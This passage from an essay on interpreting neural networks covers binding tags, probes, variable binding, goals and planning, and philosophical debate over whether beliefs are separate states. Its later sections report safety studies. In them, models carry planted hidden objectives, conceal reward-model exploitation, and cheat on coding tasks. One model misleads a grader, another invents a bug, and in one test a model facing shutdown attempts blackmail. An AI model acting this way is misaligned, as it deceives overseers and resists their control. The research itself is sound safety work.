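The tags are also fairly independent of the subject matter. Feng and Steinhardt took tags from a task about coloured shapes and inserted them into the task about countries. With three pairs in the text, the model's accuracy was 71 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for the countries task's own tags and 33 per cent for guessing. Tags from a set of short biographies gave only 47 per cent, and in one question-answering task the model used a different method.

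Feng and Steinhardt found that a mixture of two tags often works as a new tag, and that the model confuses tags that are too close together. In this respect the tags differ from the discrete symbols on a classical machine's tape.

### What happens in longer lists

Feng and Steinhardt mostly used two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to 20 and found that models then combine three ways of looking up an answer. For example, given the list "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", a model might find what Tim loves by using his clause's position in the list, which is fourth. It might use Tim's name to find the word bound to it. Or it might already have a pointer straight to "tea".

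To tell these possibilities apart, the experimenters ran the model on a second list, "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", and asked what Ann loves. They copied the activation at the end of this question into the run on the first list. If the activation meant "second position", the model should answer "jam", which is second in the first list. If it meant "whatever goes with Ann", the model should answer "ale". If it was a pointer to "pie", the model should answer "pie".

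All three effects appeared in nine models with between 2 and 72 billion weights. Position determined the answer at the beginning and end of a list. In the middle, it was less precise and accounted for only about 20 per cent of the answers in one model, and the other two effects partly made up for this. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote a formula that added the three effects, with a spread-out peak for position and sharp peaks for the other two. Its predictions scored about 0.95 out of 1 for similarity to the model's own probabilities. A formula that used only exact position scored 0.44, worse than treating every answer as equally likely.

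Models may also not keep a full record of a changing situation. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examined texts in which objects move in and out of seven boxes. Probes could not consistently extract the contents of all the boxes from Llama-3.1-70B's activations at the last word, whereas probes of Othello-GPT could extract the whole board. Llama-3.1-70B could still look up a particular box when a question required it.

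### Reading a whole proposition

Binding tags offer a way to read propositions off a network, as well as separate concepts. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built a method on them that works in three steps:

1. One probe checks the activation at each word for names, and another checks it for countries. On the example, they find "Greg", "Laura", "Italy" and "France".
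2. For each country, the method calculates how well its tag matches the tag of each name.
3. It pairs the country with the best-matching name and writes down the result, such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

The second step requires knowing which part of an activation is the tag. To find out, the researchers first moved the two tags to their midpoint, so the model could only guess who lived where. They then looked for pairs of directions that restored the right answers when they added one at the names and the other at the countries.

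The researchers trained the probes on simple sentences about two people's homes, jobs and favourite foods, then tested them on short stories with the same content and on Spanish translations of those stories. The score was the number of propositions in both the probes' list and the correct list, divided by the number in either. If each list has six propositions and they share five, the score is 5/7, or 0.71. The probes came within 10 per cent of the score from prompting a model for the same information.

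The probes were more accurate than the model's own answers when misleading instructions in the prompt, a hidden trigger planted in training, or gender stereotypes distorted those answers. For example, a model might read that a woman is a doctor and a man is a nurse, represent this correctly in its internal state, and still answer according to the stereotype.

Chalmers calls this approach suggestive, and thinks something similar might combine the features of a sparse autoencoder into propositions. He also notes that it is far from open-ended. The probes recognise only words from fixed lists, and the method infers the relation from the type of word, so a country always yields "lives in". It can't distinguish "Greg lives in Italy" from "Greg has never lived in Italy". It also doesn't cover "John loves Mary", the example at the centre of the old debate. John and Mary are both names, and knowing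 that they belong together doesn't show who loves whom. Feng and colleagues leave to future work the binding of people to roles, which Smolensky's tensor products were meant to achieve.

### Learning to follow a chain

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, studied how a network comes to bind things in the first place. They trained a transformer with about 38 million weights to read short programs such as this one:

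b = 8, q = b, z = q, what is z?

To get the answer, 8, the network has to go from z to q, from q to b and from b to 8. The real programs had 16 such assignments, with chains of up to four steps and other chains that didn't lead to the answer. The network could not memorize the answers, because any letter could stand for any digit or for another letter.

It learned in three stages.

| Training steps | Accuracy | What the network did |
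|---|---|---|
| Up to 800 | About 12 per cent | Answered with a digit, but more or less at random |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | Up to 56 per cent | Mostly gave the digit on the first or second line |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | Over 99 per cent | Followed the chain |

The shortcut in the second stage worked as often as it did because long chains tended to start near the top of a program.

To trace how the trained network found its answer, Wu and colleagues ran it on a second program in which the 8 was a different digit. They copied activations from that run into the first, one place at a time, and noted where this changed the answer. In the middle layers, the digit moved from "8" to the "b" in "q = b", then to the "q" in "z = q", and finally to the question. Particular attention heads moved it at each step. One head took part in both the second and third steps, which is some evidence that the network was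 repeating the same operation.

Wu and colleagues also found that the network used one set of directions for the digit and another for the letter naming the variable. Swapping only the digit directions between two programs changed the answer as expected in 92 per cent of cases, and swapping only the letter directions did so in 87 per cent. Although nobody had designed it to, the network thus used its residual stream much as a computer uses memory, with names as addresses and digits as contents.

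However, the network never dropped its earlier shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, its first layers still copied that digit straight to the end, and the chain-following mechanism overrode the shortcut only when the shortcut would have given the wrong answer. The researchers could also trace the digit only partway along the longest chains. Because each step takes place in a later layer than the last, a network of fixed depth can probably follow only a limited number of steps in one pass, whereas a classical machine could repeat the same step indefinitely.

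### Patterns and syllogisms

In 2025, Yukang Yang and colleagues looked for similar mechanisms in large language models continuing abstract patterns, such as ABA, where the third item repeats the first. They described three groups of attention heads that work in sequence. Heads in early layers turn the items into variables based on how they relate to each other, so that any first item can count as A. Heads in the middle layers predict which variable comes next, and later heads retrieve the item that variable stands for. The middle step is the closest of these findings to a rule that ignores content.

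Geonhee Kim, Marco Valentino and André Freitas found a less tidy mechanism for syllogisms of the form "All A are B, all B are C, therefore all A are C". One group of components suppresses the middle term, B, which leaves C as the answer. This works for arbitrary letters, but other attention heads bring in knowledge about the world, which can interfere with the logic when a syllogism is about real things. People also reason differently about a rule on drinking ages than about one on vowels and even numbers, so the interference does not make the models less like people. It does mean that a syllogism's content can affect how the models apply the rule, which would not happen in a classical machine.

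### Neither half of the dilemma

Dehaene and Naccache see signs of symbols in the J-space, the part of a model's activity made up of a few word directions. Activity there is "spiky", with most values close to zero and a few very large. They would expect this from a continuous system that imitates discrete symbols, as they believe the human brain does. But this is weak evidence for their view, because any network that uses only a few of its features at a time will have spiky activity, whether or not it can combine those features into anything like a sentence.

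The experiments on binding are stronger evidence. Wu and colleagues' transformer learned to use variables without having them built in, which counts against the first half of the dilemma, at least as a claim about what networks can do. The first half is better supported as a claim about what networks do by default, since Lake and Baroni's network was systematic only within the range of its training and had gaps even there. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) concludes that networks still lack human-like compositionality, and Goodale and Mascarenhas say much the same of all networks without special built-in constraints. The failures of one small transformer are far too little evidence for that conclusion about networks in general.

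Classicists can reply that a network with tags, addresses and variables fits the second half of the dilemma, because it is a symbol system made of units. But if the network merely implemented a symbol system, a description in terms of symbols should account for its behaviour, including most of its errors. A program that looks up Tim in a list does equally well wherever he appears, whereas language models do better at some positions than others. The formula that predicts their answers has to include approximate position as well as pointers. Classicists could attribute the imprecision to imperfect memory, as they do when people lose track of long sentences. That explanation would be more convincing if the models had a single, noisy way of looking things up, but they have three, and how much each contributes depends on where the item is.

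The findings therefore fit best with a third possibility, that networks can learn operations that are nearly but not exactly symbolic. This is close to Smolensky's view that symbolic descriptions are only approximately true.

Results from small networks support this only in part. Wu and colleagues' transformer learned to bind variables, so the architecture can do it, and larger transformers have the same basic parts. But theirs was trained only on programs, and a model trained on ordinary text may not use the same mechanism. The evidence from pretrained models is more direct. Feng and Steinhardt's swaps worked better in larger models, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same mixture of methods across three families of models. Both studies used lists of simple facts, though, and none of these experiments examined the largest commercial models or tested whether a model binds the parts of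 a thought as complicated as "Sue thinks that John loves Mary".

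## Can goals and plans be found inside a network?

A chess program that represents the coming loss of its queen may be predicting the loss, trying to avoid it or planning it as a sacrifice. A probe could detect that representation in all three cases without showing which one applies.

Researchers can't easily train a probe for goals, because they would need examples with known answers. Anyone can check whether "keys" is plural, and the rules of Othello determine the colour of every disc. But developers know only what they rewarded a network for, and the network may have learned to pursue something else that coincided with the reward. Chalmers notes that probing works for belief-like states but doesn't obviously extend to goals unless researchers have independent information about what the goals are.

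Behaviour provides some evidence of a system's goals. Chalmers cites a classic principle that a system desires an outcome roughly when it acts in ways that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true. We therefore need to know something about a system's beliefs to work out its goals. A chess player who leaves the queen undefended may want to lose it, or may not have noticed the threat.

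We also need to distinguish goals from plans and tendencies. A robot vacuum cleaner that always turns right at a wall may keep ending up in the same corner. It has a tendency to reach that corner, but nothing inside it represents the corner. Another robot stores the position of its charging dock and heads there from anywhere in the house. If someone changes the stored position, it heads for the new place, so it has a represented goal. If it has also worked out a route, such as through the hall and then left at the kitchen, it has a plan. If someone moves the furniture, the first robot may end up in a different corner, while the second will look for another way to its dock.

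### The case against looking for goals

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure objectively whether a system has a goal. One definition it criticises, by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, is that a system is directed towards an outcome to the extent that we can predict its decisions by assuming it is trying to achieve that outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse in a grid where every route ends in a black hole. Wandering at random gets the mouse there as well as any strategy would, so its behaviour fits the assumption that it is trying to reach the black hole. A defender of the definition can reply that a goal must be an outcome the mouse's choices affect, but whether they affect this one depends on how we model the situation.

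It is harder to say exactly which goal a system has, because everything we have observed it do so far may fit several goals. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. A tennis player may be trying to win, or to win by a certain margin.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue against looking inside a system to find its goals, because goals are multiply realisable, meaning that different systems can pursue the same goal through different internal mechanisms. Even a single system may have several mechanisms for one goal. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 linear networks, each on one of two artificial tasks. Each task was to separate two clouds of random points, and the clouds' centres and spreads differed between the tasks. They then gave the networks' raw weights to another classifier, which had to identify the task each network had learned.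 Linear and non-linear classifiers both did no better than chance once there were enough networks for a reliable result.

This experiment shows less than it may seem to. Consider a very small linear network with two layers and one weight in each:

y = w₂w₁x

A network that multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3 computes y = 6x, and so does one that multiplies by −1 and then by −6. The two sets of weights look unrelated, but anyone could discover that the networks do the same thing by multiplying the weights or trying a few inputs. So a classifier can fail to extract a task from raw weights even though the weights determine what the network does. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that their classifiers' limitations might explain the result, but they think the deeper reason is that networks don't encode goals directly.

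Most researchers who look for goals examine the activations of one network while it performs a task and then change those activations, rather than comparing the weights of many separately trained networks, as this experiment did. A network that sorts points into two groups also has a goal only in a weak sense, since it takes no actions and doesn't need to represent any outcome. The experiment is some evidence against a universal goal detector, trained on some networks and then applied to others, but it has little bearing on whether researchers can find out how one particular agent keeps track of its goal.

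The argument that we can't determine exactly which goal a system has is stronger, because no finite set of experiments could rule out every alternative description. Researchers can still test the differences that matter to them, for example by offering the mouse a different cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard don't object to using measures of goal-directedness as practical tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions.

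### A cheese signal that researchers could move

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network that had learned a goal nobody intended. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained it to find a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right corner instead.

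In about 5,000 mazes where the network had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time. Mini and colleagues predicted its choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy using only three distances between the cheese, the corner and the point where the routes divide. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they allowed for the number of steps. They concluded that the network has at least two goals, and that nearby cheese activates one of them.

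The researchers then looked for activations that tracked the position of the cheese. About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers. In 11 of these grids, high values marked where the cheese was. To test whether the network used these 11 grids, the researchers replaced them with the same grids from another maze. The network's preferred move at the decision point changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

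The researchers could also edit the signal by hand. When they set just one of the 32,768 activations to a high value, the network often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They scored each possible destination by the probabilities p₁ to pₙ that the network gave to the n moves leading there:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

In small mazes with no cheese, the average score was 0.647 when the researchers edited one grid and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese at the destination worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese. This redundancy is an example of what Rajcic and Søgaard call multiple realisation, but the maze researchers still found part of the mechanism.

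The signal itself may be closer to a belief about where the cheese is than to a goal, with the rest of the network treating that location as a destination. Mini and colleagues also recorded how the activations changed when they put cheese in a maze, and subtracted that change. The network then became much less likely to go for the cheese, and often behaved as if it could not see any. Adding the change a second time did not make the network seek cheese more, although we might expect it to if the signal measured how strongly cheese attracted it. If the signal is more like a belief, the network's goal consists of the signal together with the way later layers respond to it, just as the robot's goal consists of a stored position and a habit of going there.

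Mini and colleagues did not find similar grids for the corner. They found a vector that drew the network further towards the corner when added, but subtracting it did not keep the network away. The network may represent the corner as a destination, or it may only tend to go up and to the right.

### Arrows on a Sokoban board

Plans are easier to label than goals because researchers can wait to see what an agent does. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to look for plans in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. A careless push can leave a box stuck and make the puzzle impossible to solve, so planning ahead helps.

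The network had learned by trial and error and had no separate component for predicting the results of its moves. It did better when given extra time to compute before moving, which suggests planning but doesn't prove it. Bush and colleagues therefore counted the agent as planning only if it formed sequences of possible future actions, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

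They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. Other probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. The labels came from recordings of the rest of the game. Although each probe had only 160 parameters, they did far better than probes that received the board itself, so the network had evidently already computed much of the answer.

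When the researchers drew the predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes changed over time. In one case, the agent began with a short route, dropped it when it turned out to be impossible, and formed a longer one. It extended some routes forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and worked on several at once. These are individual examples rather than measurements, but we would expect to see them if the agent was evaluating its plans. Bush and colleagues also report that they could make the agent form and carry out a different plan by changing its internal representation of the plan.

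This is better evidence of planning than anyone has found in Othello-GPT. However, the arrows show how the agent will get the boxes to the targets, not a separate state that makes this its aim. The agent may not need one, because it only ever had one task and training could have built the goal into the way it searches for routes. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a comparable result from Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues, who found brain activity in mice that tracked an animal's progress through a task rather than the particular goal it would reach.

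### A language model on a grid

A language model learns its task from the prompt, so it can't have each task built in. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a text grid and asked it to move one step at a time to a square marked as the goal. On 7 by 7 grids, 97.3 per cent of its moves were the best available, compared with 78.7 per cent on 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

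The model handled subgoals well. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal. But in similar grids with a key and no door, it picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. If so, training gave it a tendency that competed with the goal in the prompt.

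They then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from activations recorded just before the model began its written reasoning. A probe with a hidden layer classified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. On 11 by 11 grids, it classified 75.7 per cent correctly, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe. The decoded maps were blurred and often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal, though the most likely square was on average less than two steps from the right one. Accuracy fell from about 75 to 60 per cent after the model had reasoned, perhaps because the activations then contained less about the layout and more about the next move.

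Arghal and colleagues used the maps to compare the model's actions with its apparent beliefs. They worked out the best moves on each decoded map, and 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were among them. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9 per cent on average would have been right on the decoded one. They conclude that many of the model's mistakes came from an inaccurate internal map rather than a failure to pursue its goal.

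This conclusion is plausible, but the numbers support it only weakly. About 87 per cent of the model's moves were right for the real grid, so the real grid predicted its behaviour better than its supposed beliefs did. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to the blurring, since they had to choose a single square for the goal. When they allowed several likely squares for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps fitted the moves better than the real grid did. But allowing more squares also makes it easier for any move to count as right. Some matches may also be luck, because on an open grid two of the four moves often bring the agent closer to its goal.

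Arghal and colleagues also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time using activations from before the model's reasoning, and 66.5 per cent using activations from afterwards. With the earlier activations, it got the first five moves all right 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guesses. Random guessing is a low standard, because routes often continue in the same direction for several squares. Still, the activations seem to contain a rough outline of the route.

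Interventions did not confirm that the model used the information the probes had found. Changing activations at a single layer, in the places the probes had read, had no effect. The researchers could change the model's moves only by changing all layers at once, either at the words that described the grid or just before the answer. Finding the goal square in the activations also does not show that the model aims to reach it, because a model that had to avoid the square would also need to represent its location.

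### Choosing "rabbit" before writing the line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing the features for one rhyme and activating those for another changed how the line ended, but only when the researchers intervened at the line break.

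Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the analysis on Claude Opus 4.6 with a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into English and back. The autoencoder's explanation of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation, then steered the model at that one token as they had in the experiment with even numbers. With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

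The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers suggest that the plan may be spread over several tokens or matter more at another layer. They also tried replacing the activation with one built from the edited explanation. This had no effect in Opus 4.6, but in Haiku 3.5 it consistently produced "mouse" when they used the layer that Lindsey and colleagues had identified. Since the edit contained the word "mouse", it may simply have made that word more likely.

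Even successfully changing a model's rhyme may not show much planning. *What's the plan?* (2026) distinguishes forward planning, in which the model represents a later word in advance, from backward planning, in which that representation shapes the words leading up to it. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* counts a model as planning only if it does both. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" must first write "an" instead of "a". In some models, features for "accountant" cause the choice of "an", and removing those features changes the choice.

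Rhymes are harder. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), researchers steered Qwen-3 models towards a new rhyme. In the larger models, with 8 to 14 billion weights, this changed both the rhyme and the words before it. When the researchers gave the models those new preceding words without steering, the models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60 per cent of the time. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers used only cases where the model had originally rhymed, but it suggests that the new words had not been leading up to the new rhyme.

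Probes can also find information about a coming rhyme that the model doesn't use. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes on three families of models. The probes could predict the coming rhyme at the line break, and did so better in larger models. But when Ma and Rui patched the activations, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on this information. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tested small open models on 8,640 lines and found that no change at the line break affected the rhyme, while the same changes did affect it at the point where the model wrote the rhyming word, so these models seem to improvise. However, *What's the plan?* reports implicit planning in 23 open models, some with only a billion weights, so researchers don't yet agree on how large a model must be to plan.

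Even in Claude, the plan concerns one word and lasts for one line. It shows that a model trained to produce one token at a time can prepare for a later token, but an aim that guides behaviour across many conversations would be a different kind of state.

### Auditing a model with a planted objective

To study such aims, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective in 2025. Developers often train language models with a reward model, which scores answers in place of human raters. Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 faults that all reward models supposedly share. In these documents, for example, reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and lower scores to answers that advise seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these faults and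 to conceal this.

The other five faults help to distinguish a goal from a set of habits. The model acted on its information about what reward models score highly, even where training had never rewarded it for doing so. A model that had learned only 47 habits would not be expected to exploit faults that its training text merely described.

Anthropic then had four teams investigate the model without telling them its objective. Three teams found it, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and tests of the model's behaviour. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the teams' success depended on access to the training data. That would be a serious limitation in practice, because a real model's goals may not come from any single set of documents.

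Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore repeated the audit with an AI agent as the investigator and a natural language autoencoder trained only on ordinary text. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and found explanations that described this as a known bias of reward models. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with the autoencoder uncovered the hidden motivation 12 to 15 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent for agents with other tools.

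The choice of layer also mattered. Output from an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models, while output from those trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular habits. The autoencoder mainly helped agents connect a habit they had already found to the idea behind it. It did not help them find significantly more of the habits.

There are two reasons not to treat these successes as direct readings of a goal. First, the part of the autoencoder that writes explanations began as a copy of the audited model, which had read about the Oxford study, so it might mention the study because it already knew about it, even if the activation contained only a hint. Second, an agent won by showing that the model knew its behaviour exploited documented faults, but an honest model that had read the same documents could have the same knowledge.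 The evidence that the model also aimed to exploit the faults comes mainly from its behaviour.

### "Reward", "bias" and "secretly"

The J-lens, which lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, also detected this objective. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that "reward" and "bias" were among the top 25 words at the start of the model's answers, both when it was asked for a banana bread recipe and when it was asked "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word ever appeared in a comparison model without the planted objective. The logit lens, a simpler method that ignores the intervening layers, found neither word.

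The researchers also examined a model that Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained to cheat on programming tasks. It first read documents about ways to cheat, then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, and then received safety training that removed only some of the misbehaviour. When a user asked for a function to check credit-card numbers, with no test to cheat on, the top words as the model began its answer included "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick". In a version trained without the documents or the reinforcement learning, the top words included "code" and "request".

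However, the suspicious words were already common after the model had read the documents, before reinforcement learning had rewarded cheating. At that stage, the words may have reflected what the model had read about rather than what it was disposed to do. They became more common when the model learned to cheat and less common after safety training, so they seem to follow its disposition to some extent. As with the chess program, the words alone are not enough to tell an intention to deceive from thoughts about deception.

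### Goals that nobody planted

Researchers planted these objectives so that they would know the right answer. Planting them also made them easier to find, in ways that may not apply elsewhere. The model with the hidden objective was trained on documents that described the objective in plain English, so it had already learned words for it. Reinforcement could instead produce a goal gradually, without any text that describes it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that some information in activations may be impossible to put into words, such as a hidden trigger that a model responds to but can't name.

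Their investigating agent was also told to find the cause of the model's misalignment, so its success rate doesn't show how often such an agent would report a secret motive in a model that has none. When investigators find no goal in an ordinary model, they can't tell whether they missed one or the model has none.

Some evidence suggests that these methods can also find intentions that nobody planted. Claude Mythos Preview, told during training not to use macros in a script, used one anyway and added a line declaring that it had not. Explanations from an autoencoder described this line as a way to mislead whoever graded the task. When Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug and decided to invent one, the J-lens list contained "panic" and "fake" before the model had written anything about deception. In both cases, though, the model visibly did something wrong. The explanations and the word list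 help explain what it did, but they don't show that the methods would detect an intention a model had not yet acted on.

An experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes closer to this. In the blackmail test, where the model faces being shut down, words such as "leverage" and "threat" appeared in the J-lens list before the model had written anything, but it did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. The researchers then removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The model now wrote that it was in a test in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180. This revealed a tendency that ordinary testing had missed, but it doesn't show that the model had a standing goal of avoiding shutdown. In most runs the model still refused on ethical grounds.

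The maze network's tendency to head for the corner is a clearer case of a direction that training produced by accident, but researchers discovered it by watching the network go there instead of to the cheese. In a stricter test of these methods, one team could identify an unintended goal of this kind from behaviour, and another could try to find it from activations recorded only while the network behaved as intended.

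## Must beliefs and goals be separate parts of a system?

The network that plays Sokoban may have no separate state that represents its goal. Whether it then has a goal depends on what goals are. If a goal must be a distinct state that can act by itself, researchers can look for that state, but there may be none to find if having a goal only means acting in ways that the goal explains well. Around 1990, philosophers argued in detail about the same question for beliefs, using networks with about twenty units.

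### Which belief did the work?

*Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) starts from how people ordinarily explain each other's actions. Suppose Alice went to her office, where she wanted to send some emails and talk to her research assistant. We assume there is a fact about which desire made her go. She may have gone only to talk to the assistant, although the emails would have been reason enough on another day.

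We explain beliefs in the same way. A butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. Either belief would lead him to conclude that the butler is lying, and he may have used one or both. People also seem to lose beliefs one at a time. Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

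Ramsey and colleagues use the term "propositional modularity" for the view that beliefs and desires are separate states with contents, and that any one of them can help cause an action while others play no part. Many psychological models of memory fitted this view. In one type, each remembered proposition has its own node in a diagram, linked to nodes for the concepts involved, so a researcher can delete one memory without changing the others.

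### Sixteen propositions in 73 numbers

To show what a mind without such separate states might be like, Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network, Network A, to judge sixteen propositions true or false. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Half of the input stood for an animal and the other half for something it might have:

| Proposition | Input | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
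| Dogs have fur | 11000011 00001111 | True |
| Dogs have paws | 11000011 00110011 | True |
| Fish have fins | 11110000 00001100 | True |
| Cats have fins | 11001100 00001100 | False |

Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for all ten true propositions and below 0.1 for all six false ones. The network also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in its training set.

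Everything the network had learned was in 68 weights and five constants, with one constant for each hidden or output unit. No group of these 73 numbers stored the proposition that dogs have fur. Each answer depended on many of the numbers, and each number affected many answers. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether one stored proposition played a part in a given judgement while another did not.

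They then trained Network B on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the new proposition. They also argue that the many possible networks that store "Dogs have fur" have nothing in common that a theory of networks could describe. In everyday psychology, by contrast, people who believe that dogs have fur form a natural group that we can generalise about.

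If human memory works like these networks, and if the networks describe thinking itself rather than the hardware beneath a symbol system, then beliefs do not exist. They would be like caloric, the fluid that scientists once identified with heat, which turned out not to exist. Ramsey and colleagues did not claim that memory does work like this. They expected Fodor and Pylyshyn to like the argument and reason in reverse, from the certainty that people have beliefs to the conclusion that minds are not such networks.

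### Spread out, but still separate

The argument concludes that a proposition has no separate effect because no separate part of the network stores it. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, replies that this conclusion does not follow. A gene can have a distinct effect on an organism even if the molecules that make it up are not a natural unit for a chemist. In the same way, a belief could have distinct effects even if it is widely scattered in the network.

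A made-up network with four inputs and one output shows how this is possible. Let three propositions have the codes

A = (1, 1, 1, 1), B = (1, −1, 1, −1), C = (1, 1, −1, −1)

and let an output of 1 mean "true" and 0 mean "no opinion". To store all three as true, we add up the codes and divide by four:

w = (A + B + C)/4 = (0.75, 0.25, 0.25, −0.25)

Multiplying these weights by the code for any of the three propositions and adding up the results gives 1. All four weights contribute to every answer. Subtracting C/4 changes every weight, giving (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0), but removes only one belief. The network still gives 1 for A and B but now gives 0 for C. We can also tell which stored proposition was active. When the input is A, the part of the weights that came from A contributes 1 to the output, and the parts that came from B and C contribute 0.

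In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, Forster and Saidel likewise offered a concrete network as a counterexample to the claim that representations stored in the same connections must all be active together. According to Egan, a single representation can be added to or deleted from their network, even though it is spread over many connections. A counterexample of this kind works only if the same parts both act separately and are spread out.

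The made-up network separates its beliefs neatly because the three codes are at right angles. In Network A, by contrast, the codes for "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have paws" share six of their eight active inputs, and all sixteen propositions have to pass through four hidden units. Ramsey and colleagues may therefore be right about Network A but wrong to generalise to all networks that store information this way. In networks between these two extremes, beliefs would act independently of one another to varying degrees.

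Network B is also weak evidence about what adding a belief does, because two networks trained on the same propositions will usually end up with different weights if they start from different random weights. A better test would be to teach Network A the seventeenth proposition and see what changes.

Work by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell also offers a reply to the claim that such networks have nothing in common. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on connectionism, they compared activations instead of weights and found that networks with different structures developed strongly similar patterns of activation when trained on the same task. Ramsey and colleagues had looked for a common feature in the weights, where it was least likely to appear.

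### Are beliefs in the activations?

Several people had suggested to Ramsey and colleagues that the activations might also serve as the separate states. When Network A processes "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units have the activations (21, 75, 73, 12). These four numbers define a point in a four-dimensional space. Each proposition produces its own point, so perhaps that point is the belief.

Ramsey and colleagues object that beliefs last even when nobody is thinking about them, whereas the network has the activation pattern for a proposition only while it processes that proposition, and it can have only one such pattern at a time. We might instead identify the belief with the network's standing disposition to produce the pattern, but all these dispositions come from the same weights, so Clouseau's belief about the hotel could not have an effect while his belief about the train had none.

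In *Dealing in Futures*, the philosopher Andy Clark considers a more flexible version in which a whole region of activation space stands for, say, a mouse eating sesame seeds. He sees no reason why a creature with such a region and behaviour as complex as ours should not count as believing that a mouse is eating sesame seeds. But he doubts that single networks have regions for such familiar contents, because brain damage can cause oddly specific losses. This suggests that many specialised networks each do a small part of what we call knowing a face or an object. He therefore attributes beliefs to whole organisms, and thinks ordinary talk of belief could be true even if no part of the brain corresponded to a particular belief.

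Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, a review of a book by Clark, asks when a pattern inside a neural network starts to represent anything. These patterns change gradually during training, so representation either begins at a particular moment or comes in degrees. Stich complains that Clark does not say which.

Modern language models weaken the objection that a network has only one pattern at a time. A transformer has an activation at every word, and each can lie along many directions at once. The experiments with Greg and Laura showed that researchers can change what a model takes from a text by altering its binding tags, without changing the weights. The model picks up such facts one at a time, as Henry does when someone tells him where the keys are. This makes its representation of what it has just read look fairly modular. The evidence does not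 cover what the model learned in training, which is still in the weights when nobody is asking about it.

### What if Clouseau had not believed it?

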